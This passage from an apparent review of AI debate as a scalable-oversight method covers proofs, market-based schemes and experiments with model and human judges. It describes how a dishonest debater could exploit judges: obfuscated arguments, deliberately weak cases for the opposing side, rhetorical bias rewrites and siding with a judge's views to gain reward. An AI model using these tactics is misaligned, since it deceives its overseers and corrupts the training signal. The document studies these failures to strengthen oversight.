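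Unlimited computing power is the least realistic of these assumptions, since the honest side might need far more of it than the liar. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed this assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In their basic protocol, the proposer writes out its whole argument step by step, the critic points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest player wins using not much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

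They extended the result to steps that depend on human opinion. In their example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because of a flaw in its method. The model must also estimate how likely a human reader is to agree that the flaw exists, say three in four. If the critic objects, people read the study, and the proposer wins if roughly three quarters of them agree.

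The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, provided that small errors in individual judgements cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. But with the constants in the researchers' proof, the judge would draw tens of millions of samples for the one disputed step, even in a favourable case. They chose these constants to make the proof work, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer samples.

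This result assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately, which the researchers concede may overestimate the debaters. It also assumes that somebody can write out the full argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impossible because an argument that is short for an AI system can become far too long to produce once every step has to make sense to a human.

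It is also unclear whether the opponent is needed. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors argued for competition because the classic theorems about checking a single untrusted adviser fail when some steps depend on human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to the single-adviser approach and extends it to some calculations that include such steps.

### Flaws that neither side can find

If the proposer cannot write everything out, it can expand only the part that the critic disputes, as in the prime-counting example. A dishonest proposer can exploit this. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime when the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both players that the claim is false. The proposer then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of these claims must be false, but the critic would have to factor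 the number to know which, and there is no known way to do that in a reasonable time. The critic can only guess, and will probably choose a range that contains no factor.

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. It came up in their experiments with human debaters as well as in theory. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument requires both players to be honest at the game's global equilibrium, and obfuscation threatens this because it lets a dishonest debater force at least a draw.

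*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's task. The proposer still divides its claim into smaller ones, but the critic only has to estimate the probability that each is true. The proposer then picks one and says whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low. If the proposer is right about the direction, it receives a reward proportional to the critic's error.

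Suppose the proposer makes ten smaller claims, one of them false, and neither player knows which. The critic gives each a probability of 0.9. The proposer picks one, which is most likely true, and in that case the critic is wrong by only 0.1. If the proposer divides that claim in the same way, the error falls to about 0.01. The proposer gains almost nothing from a flaw it cannot locate, and the critic no longer has to find it.

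The researchers prove that a critic with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest proposer can keep that proposer's average reward low. They also prove that an honest proposer always receives at least a fixed reward if it can answer every smaller claim correctly and its argument is stable, meaning that slightly changing the probabilities of the smaller claims cannot change the conclusion much. If both conditions hold for nearly all questions, the proposer answers nearly all questions correctly at equilibrium. An earlier version of the paper contained an error in the main theorem, which three of the researchers corrected by redefining stability.

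The definition requires that, for some number ρ, if each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning a quarter of those favourable studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10.

A correct answer loses if all the available arguments for it are unstable, because the critic can give low probabilities to many parts of such an argument. The researchers accept this as the safe way to fail, since the protocol cannot distinguish an unstable argument from an obfuscated one. But in training, this means that some true answers get no more reward than false ones. Stability also affects how much computing power the critic may need. An honest proposer is guaranteed a reward of 1 / ρ^(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number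 of times it divides its claim. With a ρ of 4 and five divisions, that is 1/4096 of the largest reward available in the last round. The proof allows the critic computing power that grows with the inverse square of this figure, which here is a factor of nearly 17 million. These are worst-case bounds, and a real critic might need much less.

All three theories assume the judge answers the final small question correctly. They address biases that appear when the judge faces the whole problem, but offer no protection against bias on that final question.

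### When the debaters have to learn what convinces the judge

The results so far describe play after both players have found their best strategies. In training, a policy has to learn from verdicts what convinces the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models this stage. In each round the proposer answers a question, the two sides argue, and the only feedback they get is the judge's verdict. The paper counts how often the proposer's answer is wrong.

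The first result concerns what each debater should try to minimise. Earlier theory gives each side a loss for every round it fails to win. Minimising the worst-case loss does not help choose between critics, because a proposer that always gives the right answer with an unanswerable argument beats every critic in every round. By this standard, a critic that never objects is as good as any other.

They give an example with one question, two answers and two arguments. If the proposer uses the decisive argument, the judge gives the true answer whatever the critic says. If it uses the weak argument, the judge gives whichever answer the critic names. The proposer keeps any combination of answer and argument that wins and discards any that loses. If the critic always names the proposer's own answer, then one time in four the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, wins, and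 repeats them for ever. On average, it is therefore wrong in at least a quarter of rounds, although it hardly ever loses.

Lechner and her co-authors propose minimising regret instead. A critic's regret is its losses minus those that no critic could have avoided. In the example, a critic with no regret always names the other answer, so every wrong combination loses at once and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. They also prove a general bound: the number of wrong answers is at most the two debaters' combined regret, so if both keep their regret low, the policy must be mostly right.

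This result concerns which goals support a guarantee, and it does not predict that a trained critic would become agreeable. Kenton and colleagues rewarded their critic during training for every vote it won from the proposer it actually faced, which gave it an incentive to object.

Low regret may also be unattainable. In another example, opposed debaters who minimise worst-case regret can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while two debaters who cooperate to find out what the judge considers correct make at most one mistake. The researchers conclude that cooperative training deserves more attention. In practice, however, debaters with a shared reward could just as easily cooperate to obtain favourable verdicts. In the model they share the goal of being right, which a developer without ground truth cannot reward directly.

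The last main result concerns judges who make mistakes. Suppose cooperating debaters would make at most *m* errors while learning from a perfect judge, but the judge gives a corrupted verdict in *k* rounds. For some families of judges, every learner then makes a number of errors proportional to *k* × *m*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers except for *k* corrupted ones, the number is close to *k* when *k* is large. With *m* = 20 and *k* = 100, and ignoring constant factors, debate could lead to about 2,000 errors and ordinary learning to fewer than 200. These are worst cases, but they suggest that a small *b* can do more harm in training than its size implies.

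### Where the market settles

Hubinger's scheme, which rewards an adversary for moving a prediction of the human's final view, also settles on the estimate that no further argument would move. Hubinger describes this estimate as what the human would believe after hearing all the arguments. In terms of the model, the market settles on *e* rather than *t*. Commenters on his post objected that a belief nobody can shift may still be false, and he agreed that some false arguments might convince people more than any true one, even after every counterargument. He thought the result would probably still be better than debate's, but did not hold this view strongly.

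Some questions would take people too long to settle. One commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about this for centuries without reaching a stable view, so it is unclear what a predictor trained on quicker questions would output. Hubinger replied that the output depends on how neural networks generalise to cases unlike their training data, which nobody can yet predict.

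The commenter who expected the adversary to gain by arguing unpredictably gave an example with coins. The human can look at only one coin at a time and estimates the number of heads by counting half a head for each unseen coin. An adversary that always reveals every coin soon earns no reward. One that sometimes reveals a random coin and sometimes stays silent keeps earning rewards, because the predictor can't predict what the human will see. Hubinger answered that such an adversary isn't short-sighted in the sense he requires, since it accounts for how its own behaviour affects the predictor. The commenter doubted that ordinary training would produce an adversary that is short-sighted in that sense.

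The same commenter argued that debate is the more powerful scheme. Suppose the task is to add 1,024 numbers and the human can add only two at a time. In a debate, the critic disputes half of the total, then half of that half, and so on, which settles the dispute in ten steps. In the market, the human has to work out the answer from the arguments presented and has no reason to trust a claim about half of the list, so the full sum takes about a thousand small additions. The commenter placed debate in PSPACE and the market in the much weaker class of problems whose answers are easy to check.

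Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own estimates for each half. If these are right for short lists, the human only has to add two of them, and the estimates become right for longer and longer lists. He claimed that this version of the market could in principle settle any question that a computer can. The commenter objected that the human would then be trusting estimates that nobody had checked, and that these could support each other in a circle. The predictor might justify 8 − 5 = 2 by its claim that 2 + 5 = 8, and the second claim by the first. In a debate, the opponent can point out the circle, at least if it fits in the exchange. Neither side had experimental results.

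Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, generalise the scheme from predictions to any decision. Agents with the same knowledge take turns giving information. At the end, the evaluator scores each contribution by how much it improved the decision, judged in light of everything the agents have said.

Scoring at the end discourages agents from leaving out context, as one of their examples shows. An event has a 10 per cent chance of happening. An agent knows a fact that raises the estimate to 40 per cent, and a piece of context that brings it back to 20. If the evaluator scores the agent at once, using the expected logarithm of the forecast, the agent gets about 0.31 for the fact alone and 0.04 for the fact with its context, so it leaves the context out. If the evaluator scores at the end, another agent can add the context and get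 about 0.09, and the first agent then gets −0.05 for the fact alone.

At equilibrium, the first agent gives information that no later agent can profitably add to, and the others stay silent. This information need not be the best available, because arguments have a cost. In a second example, one argument correctly shows that the evaluator should change its choice. A low-cost counterargument appears to refute it, and the reply would cost 100 times as much as the decision is worth, so the first agent does not make the correct argument. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the result can never be worse than the best answer by more than the cost of defending that answer, but they have not done so. A proposer with a word limit faces a similar problem when a critic can raise a one-line objection that takes a page to answer.

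## Experiments on whether judges decide better after hearing the other side

The theorems leave open whether ordinary judges give more accurate verdicts after hearing the other side. Experiments can test this without training any models. Researchers prompt existing models to argue about questions with known answers, show the arguments to a judge, and count the correct verdicts.

### A critic that checks the answer

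Elasky and colleagues chose tasks where the problem and the proposed answer give the judge all the information it needs. The judge, always a weaker model than the proposer, only had to say whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems, where a correct program passes hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out a rule from example grids and produce the final grid exactly.

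For each problem the researchers kept the proposer's answer fixed and varied what the judge read:

- the answer alone
- the answer and two speeches by the proposer in its defence (consultancy)
- the answer and the critic's opening statement, which could agree or disagree with it
- the answer and two rounds of speeches by proposer and critic (debate)

Strong proposers are usually right, so a judge can look accurate by approving everything. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores for recognising correct answers and for recognising wrong ones. If 70 per cent of answers are right, a judge that approves all of them is 70 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41. The table shows the gain from debate in hundredths of this score, false approvals as a share of all verdicts, and the judge's own checking as a share of the correct verdicts that the researchers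 reviewed.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Wrong answers approved, consultancy → debate | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
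| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two, where the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about three to five points. The gains on the puzzles are imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles. For the Opus pairing, the data are compatible with a gain of anywhere from 6 to 26 points.

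Debate improved on consultancy mostly by lowering *f*, the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers. It hardly changed *t*, the rate at which the judge accepts right ones. About 26 per cent of the larger Qwen proposer's answers were wrong. Its judge approved roughly 61 per cent of these after consultancy and 33 per cent after debate, and about 95 per cent of the correct answers both times. The gap *t* − *f*, which gives a policy its incentive to be right, therefore grew from about 34 points to about 62.

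In one programming problem, for example, the task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, and the proposer's program accepted some impossible totals. When the judge read the answer alone, it worked through the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for *n* nodes is 2*n* − 1. The judge then tried three nodes with a total of 3, saw that the program's tree added up to 5, and rejected the program.

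A critic can also make a judge less likely to reject correct answers. When the Opus judge read answers alone, it wrongly rejected correct ones in 21 per cent of all verdicts. Adding the critic's opening statement cut this to under 1 per cent but raised false approvals from 16 to 19 per cent.

### When a critic is any use

The researchers propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads only the answer. The judge must also check the critic's statement instead of accepting or merely summarising it.

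Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained and failed in the two that did not. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the lone judge, and the judge checked much less itself when a critic was present. In one exchange, the critic correctly said that a program would fail on the input 0. The judge replied with a table falsely claiming that the program had a special case for 0, and approved it with 99 per cent confidence.

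Every debater, including those whose judges gained nothing, was better at checking answers than at producing them, with checking rates of 76 to 91 per cent and solving rates of 60 to 74 per cent. This more obvious predictor therefore did not predict which debaters' judges would gain.

The judges that gained from debate scored within three points of the critic afterwards, which suggests that the critic's accuracy limits what this kind of debate can achieve. Across the five pairings, critics endorsed a wrong answer in 7 to 20 per cent of all cases, and a judge that follows the critic will tend to repeat those mistakes.

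Elasky and colleagues call their account a hypothesis that fits five pairings and warn that it may partly reflect general differences in capability. The two conditions also succeeded or failed together, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more. A single model, Claude Opus, labeled whether the judges had done their own checking, and no person reviewed its labels.

The gain from debate also depends on how well the judge does after consultancy, where there is no critic. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to build its own test of the answer. When the researchers removed these instructions for the larger Qwen pairing, the judge did better after consultancy, and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. With the original prompt and a judge as large as the debaters, the gain was 3.3 points. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points, which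 could be chance. The judge's score after debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 in all four cases, so part of the original gain arose because the prompt had lowered the judge's score after consultancy.

### What the extra speeches added

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict after the critic's opening statement as after the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, so a single critique was enough and took less computation.

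The researchers also tested whether debate won only because it used more computation. They added a second consultant, which solved the problem independently and defended its own answer. This raised the judge's score by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing, a change well within chance, and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

This experiment did not test the opposite-argument check, because the second consultant did not have to disagree with the first. If both reached the same wrong answer, the judge heard two cases for it. The result shows that more advocacy does not replace criticism, but it provides little evidence about what happens when one advocate must argue for the opposite answer.

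Experiments like this also depend on a reliable answer key. In the team's earlier work on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate seemed to raise false approvals from 30 per cent, when the judge read the answer alone, to 90 per cent. The researchers traced the rise to unclear specifications and faulty tests, which marked programs as wrong even when they did what the task asked. They found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. They also left out mathematics problems graded by the final answer, because in pilot debates a proposer could reach the right number through an unjustified step that the critic did not challenge.

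### When the judge cannot see the evidence

Earlier results had been mixed, and much of the difference seems to come from whether the judge could see the evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and human judges reached up to 88 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters but fell with stronger consultants.

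*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which predates the DeepMind training runs, also tested mathematics, coding and logic problems in which nothing was hidden from the judge. On these problems, debate had smaller gains over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge who answered without help.

When the judge can't see the text, debaters supply evidence as well as arguments. Each side has a reason to quote passages that the other leaves out, so the judge may benefit from learning more of the story without getting better at weighing arguments. A developer who wants to score a solution the judge can already see needs the judge to weigh arguments well, and there is weaker evidence that debate helps with this.

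### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. Each participant chose between a true statement and a plausible false one and said how confident they were. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant, and chose again. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each. The consultant defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

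Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028) among the 92 people who read a debate and answered on their own. It fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among the 80 who questioned a consultant, a change easily explained by chance.

The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with other people or with models. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points before the discussion, but neither rise was statistically significant. Together, the three debate groups gained about 10 points across 324 people, which is probably a better estimate than the first group's 16 points.

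Counting changes of mind avoids the problem of unequal starting points. Debate readers corrected wrong answers about as often as consultancy readers did, but they abandoned right answers much less often. In the first debate group, 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one (35 per cent), compared with 16 of 39 in consultancy (41 per cent). Of those who began with the right answer, 4 of 38 in the debate group switched to the wrong one (11 per cent), compared with 18 of 41 in consultancy (44 per cent). In the other two debate groups, 11 and 26 per cent made this harmful switch.

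Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 after debate.

The researchers produced the false statements, and no outside expert checked either version. The questions were also simple tests of whether someone knew a fact, while the tasks that developers most want to oversee involve long chains of reasoning.

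#### Claims on which people already hold firm views

The same pattern appeared on COVID-19, a topic that had divided the public. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds. Debate and consultancy each produced 448 sessions.

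Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Each person judged several claims, so the 448 sessions provide less evidence than sessions with 448 different people would.

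Again, debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. Among judges with low initial confidence, 41 per cent of those who started out right ended up wrong after consultancy, compared with 12 per cent after debate. Of those who started out wrong, 54 per cent ended up right after consultancy and 62 per cent after debate, rates too close to tell apart.

The session counts also give estimates of *t* and *f* for human judges. The consultant argued for a randomly chosen side. Judges ended up agreeing in about 84 per cent of sessions when it argued for the true answer and about 63 per cent when it argued for the false one. An advocate rewarded for agreement would therefore earn its reward 21 percentage points more often by arguing for the true answer. In debate, the true side won about 70 per cent of the time and the false side about 30 per cent, a gap of 40 points.

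On the same measure, the gap in Carro and colleagues' first debate group was only about 15 points, because the false side still won 42 per cent of the time. In both studies, hearing the other side strengthened the incentive to be right, but false advocates still won often enough to be worth imitating in some cases.

#### A model that is usually right

In both of these studies the consultant was wrong about half the time. A real proposer will usually be right, and judges who know this may defer to it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, designed an experiment around this problem. They gave 192 participants four two-option questions each, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of the constructed language Lojban. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and for each person the model's direct answer was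 correct on exactly three of the four questions.

All participants could question the model freely. Half first read two arguments the model had written, one for each answer. This is close to the double consultancy described earlier.

Final accuracy was 73 per cent for judges who read both arguments and 69 per cent for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, so neither group did better than it would have by always accepting the model's answer.

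The two arguments did reduce deference. Over the conversation, the odds people gave to the model's answer rose about fivefold if they had not read the arguments and about threefold if they had. Those who had read the arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

For a developer building a reward, that last result may matter more than overall accuracy, because a judge who always defers rewards wrong answers as much as right ones. Showing the judge both cases may therefore improve the reward even if the judge's overall accuracy stays the same.

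But the same participants gave worse probabilities. Their Brier score was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for those who had not read the arguments. The score is based on the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims, where debaters could answer each other, debate scored better than consultancy (0.231 compared with 0.335). A developer who takes the margin from people's stated credences would need to know whether reading one-sided cases distorts them.

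Recchia and colleagues also looked at how people got the right answer when the model's direct answer was wrong, which happened in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of these, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both.

### Whether a model judge can stand in for a person

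Models will give most of the verdicts in training, so how useful the results from human judges are depends on whether models respond to opposing arguments as people do.

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to several models, and most did not improve. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

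The contrast in the paper's title is less clear than it sounds. The human judges started near 50 per cent and had much to learn from a debate, while most of the models probably knew the facts already. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. With these instructions, GPT-4o rose from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3 to 60.1, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. But the researchers told each model both to answer from its assigned viewpoint and to abandon it if the debate gave good enough reasons. They concede that the results may partly reflect how a model handles these conflicting instructions.

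The researchers suggest that debate may work best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. This fits the results for Claude Sonnet 4 and the small models, but the researchers did not vary the gap in ability directly, and people differ from models in many other ways.

Judges with similar accuracy can still reach different verdicts. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o was right 69.8 per cent of the time after debate and people 70.1 per cent, but they gave the same verdict on only 67.9 per cent of the claims. Two judges with these accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree on about 58 per cent, so the model shared some of the human judges' mistakes but also made many of its own.

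When the researchers gave GPT-4o the participants' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs, its accuracy rose to 78.5 per cent, but it did not agree with people more often after debate. The researchers see such judges as promising supervisors. Higher accuracy gives a developer better labels, but a judge meant to predict what people would conclude should also reproduce their errors.

Carro and colleagues found no reliable gain from increasing panels of model judges from three to seven. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after a debate, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Combining the independent votes of three human readers, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3 per cent accuracy, up from 45.8 per cent before the debate. Repeated votes by one model reduce random variation, but the votes share the model's biases.

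### Before anyone optimises against the judge

None of these experiments rewarded a debater for winning, so they are weak evidence of how a check would hold up as a reward.

Developers train chat models to be truthful, so these models may argue badly for a false answer. Carro and colleagues required each debater to follow a fixed general position, because otherwise the two sides might have ended up arguing for the same one. If the model on the false side argues weakly, any protocol that includes that side will look better than it should, though training the model to win would remove this weakness.

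In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, critics were allowed to agree, so their agreement was informative. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained objected to nearly every solution, so the judge learned almost nothing from the fact that it objected and had to rely on the content of the objection. A critic could therefore meet the first of the two conditions before training and fail it afterwards, even if it could still identify wrong answers.

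The experiments also miss part of the risk because the debaters defended statements chosen in advance. Carro and colleagues point out that their results therefore measure how well judges do on average, not on the answers a trained policy would choose.

Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers measure the difference between critic and judge on their own tasks before using debate to assign rewards. The proposer's errors and the critic both change during training, while the judge usually stays the same. Developers who rely on this test would therefore have to repeat it throughout training, on questions with known answers.

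## Getting equal effort and an equal hearing for both sides

Neither check's score measures whether the two sides were argued equally well. In the invented example, where the judge reaches 0.85 for A, its credence in B may fall from 0.80 to 0.30 because B is false and has few good arguments, or because the policy argued badly for B even though B is true. The margin and the reward are 0.55 in both cases.

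### How a weak opposite case earns reward

When one policy writes both cases and is rewarded on the margin between them, it can gain by raising the judge's credence in A or by lowering the judge's credence in B. If those credences start at 0.85 and 0.80, a better case for A can add at most 0.15 to the reward, while a worse case for B can add up to 0.80. This judge will believe either side, which is the situation the check is meant to catch, but most of the available reward comes from weakening the case for B. A bad case is also easier to write than a good one. The policy can refuse, concede the main point, bury each claim in caveats, leave out the best evidence, or defend a slightly different claim that is easier to reject.

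The rebuttal check has the same weakness if one policy writes both the answer and the rebuttal and is rewarded with the final verdict for both. A critic that objects only to a minor detail will leave the judge's verdict at 0.80 whether or not the answer contains a serious error.

A developer can remove the direct incentive by leaving the case for B out of training, but training still reinforces the choice of answer. Suppose the policy always hedges when it has to argue that a widely used medicine is unsafe. The answer "safe" then gets a large margin on every question about such medicines, and the policy learns to give that answer more often, even where it is wrong. Arguing some sides less well than others before training begins is enough to cause this, without any planning or deceit.

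### Sides that models argue less well

Some of the researchers who ran the experiment with 507 human judges had earlier compared how well models argue for and against their own views. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no answer key, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They put 300 such questions to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, repeating and paraphrasing them. They kept the 145 questions on which each model kept giving the same answer, and treated that answer as the model's belief. The models then debated each other in pairs, with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

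The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. They gave each model one rating for debates in which it defended its own belief and another for debates in which it argued against that belief. All four models had a higher rating when defending their own belief. Models arguing to a judge without an opponent also won more often when they defended their own belief.

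A second test suggested the opposite. GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief on a question, without being told which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers note that lying is mentally hard for people and often leads to longer, more elaborate stories, but that it is unclear whether anything similar happens in AI systems.

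The judge's own opinions may explain both results. Across repeated debates on a question, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side about 85 per cent of the time, whichever models were debating, and the researchers suspect that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs, a model would win more often when defending its own belief even if it argued no better. The researchers did not measure the judge's beliefs, so the ratings could reflect either weak advocacy or a judge who was hard to convince. A developer who sees a low credence in B cannot tell which is the cause either, and more effort on the case for B would fix only weak advocacy.

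In the same experiment, when the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's belief, the model often chose to defend the judge's side instead of its own. It rarely switched when it knew nothing about the judge. In the log-odds model, choosing the judge's side is one way to raise the margin.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance with a human audience. The 616 participants, recruited to match the UK population by sex and political affiliation, either recorded their own views on feminism or discussed it aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, or that it had gone too far, or gave it no position. Both assigned positions moved opinions in the intended direction, but "not far enough" moved them further. Opinions also moved towards "not far enough"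 when the model had no assigned position, so it was more persuasive on the side it already leaned towards.

The model also used different rhetorical techniques for the two positions. This does not prove that it made less effort for one of them, since the participants may have found that side's arguments less convincing. The model's instructions were to hold its position only "if tenable" and did not include persuading anyone.

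### Refusing and softening

Developers also train chat models not to argue for certain things. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has rewarded in training, including not generating rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views and avoiding strong partisan stances on complex issues. A model trained this way might argue cautiously for both sides, which would matter less than arguing cautiously for only one.

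Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested how readily models argue for harmful positions. They told each model to persuade a simulated user of a claim the user disbelieved. The 600 claims ranged from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence. An evaluator model sorted the replies into attempts to persuade, refusals, and replies that did neither. Many models often tried to persuade the user on harmful topics, including some on which they always refuse to help directly.

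Replies that neither refuse nor persuade are harder to notice than refusals. When the researchers told Qwen3-32B to argue for using fake online profiles to exploit minors, it instead described how police use such profiles to catch offenders. A reply like this is on topic and may be as long as the opposing case, but it does not argue for the assigned side. A judge who read it as the case for B would give B a low credence for reasons unrelated to B's merits.

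Models may hedge even on harmless topics. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by language models on public debates. On questions with clear sides, 76.1 per cent of the human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4 per cent of the models' essays. The models also supported the proposition more often than they opposed it, by 56.1 to 34.5 per cent, while people were closer to an even split. These essays show what models do by default, and instructions to argue one side firmly might narrow the gap.

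### How much unequal advocacy matters

Having an opponent does not cancel a rhetorical advantage. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about short detective stories in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They rewrote only one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. Some rewrites tried to make an early impression stick, and others added length, fallacies or jargon. Each of 369 participants read one debate and said which suspect they thought was guilty.

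The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four kinds of rewriting ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so they differed in more than style.

The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it, so an average rewrite would probably have a smaller effect. But training selects in much the same way, because it favours whatever sways the judge.

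If an 8.6-point advantage carried over to the debates about COVID-19 claims and only the false side had it, the true side's lead would shrink from 40 points to about 23. The reward would still favor a policy that is right, but much less strongly.

Giving both sides equal effort and an equal hearing does not guarantee that the true side does better. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor that argued for an assigned answer. The researchers found limited evidence that advisors were more persuasive when they argued for the truth. The advantage appeared only when participants were already very confident in their first answer, and not when the advisor only stated an answer without discussion.

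The questions may explain part of this. In a pilot, students got 47 per cent of them right, about the rate expected from guessing, so the participants probably knew little that would help them check an argument. The models had also struggled to defend some wrong answers coherently, which should have given the correct answers an advantage.

### When the hearing is unequal

Two equally good cases can get unequal treatment if one comes last. In the usual sequential format, the second debater reads the first one's speech before replying and has the final word. When Carro and colleagues used this format, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of six model pairings.

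The design makes it hard to say how much of this comes from order. The opener chose its side after reading about a judge whose views conflicted with its own, and the second speaker took the other side. The actual judge was told to be objective and held no such views, so openers may often have given up the side the judge preferred. The researchers had each model open some debates and argue both sides, but this did not balance the sides between openers and second speakers.

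How a counterargument reaches the judge also matters. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) used multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed, chosen so that the first model was right about half the time. In one condition, the first model received the other model's full reasoning as a user message in a later turn. In another, it saw both answers side by side in a single prompt and picked the one it judged more accurate.

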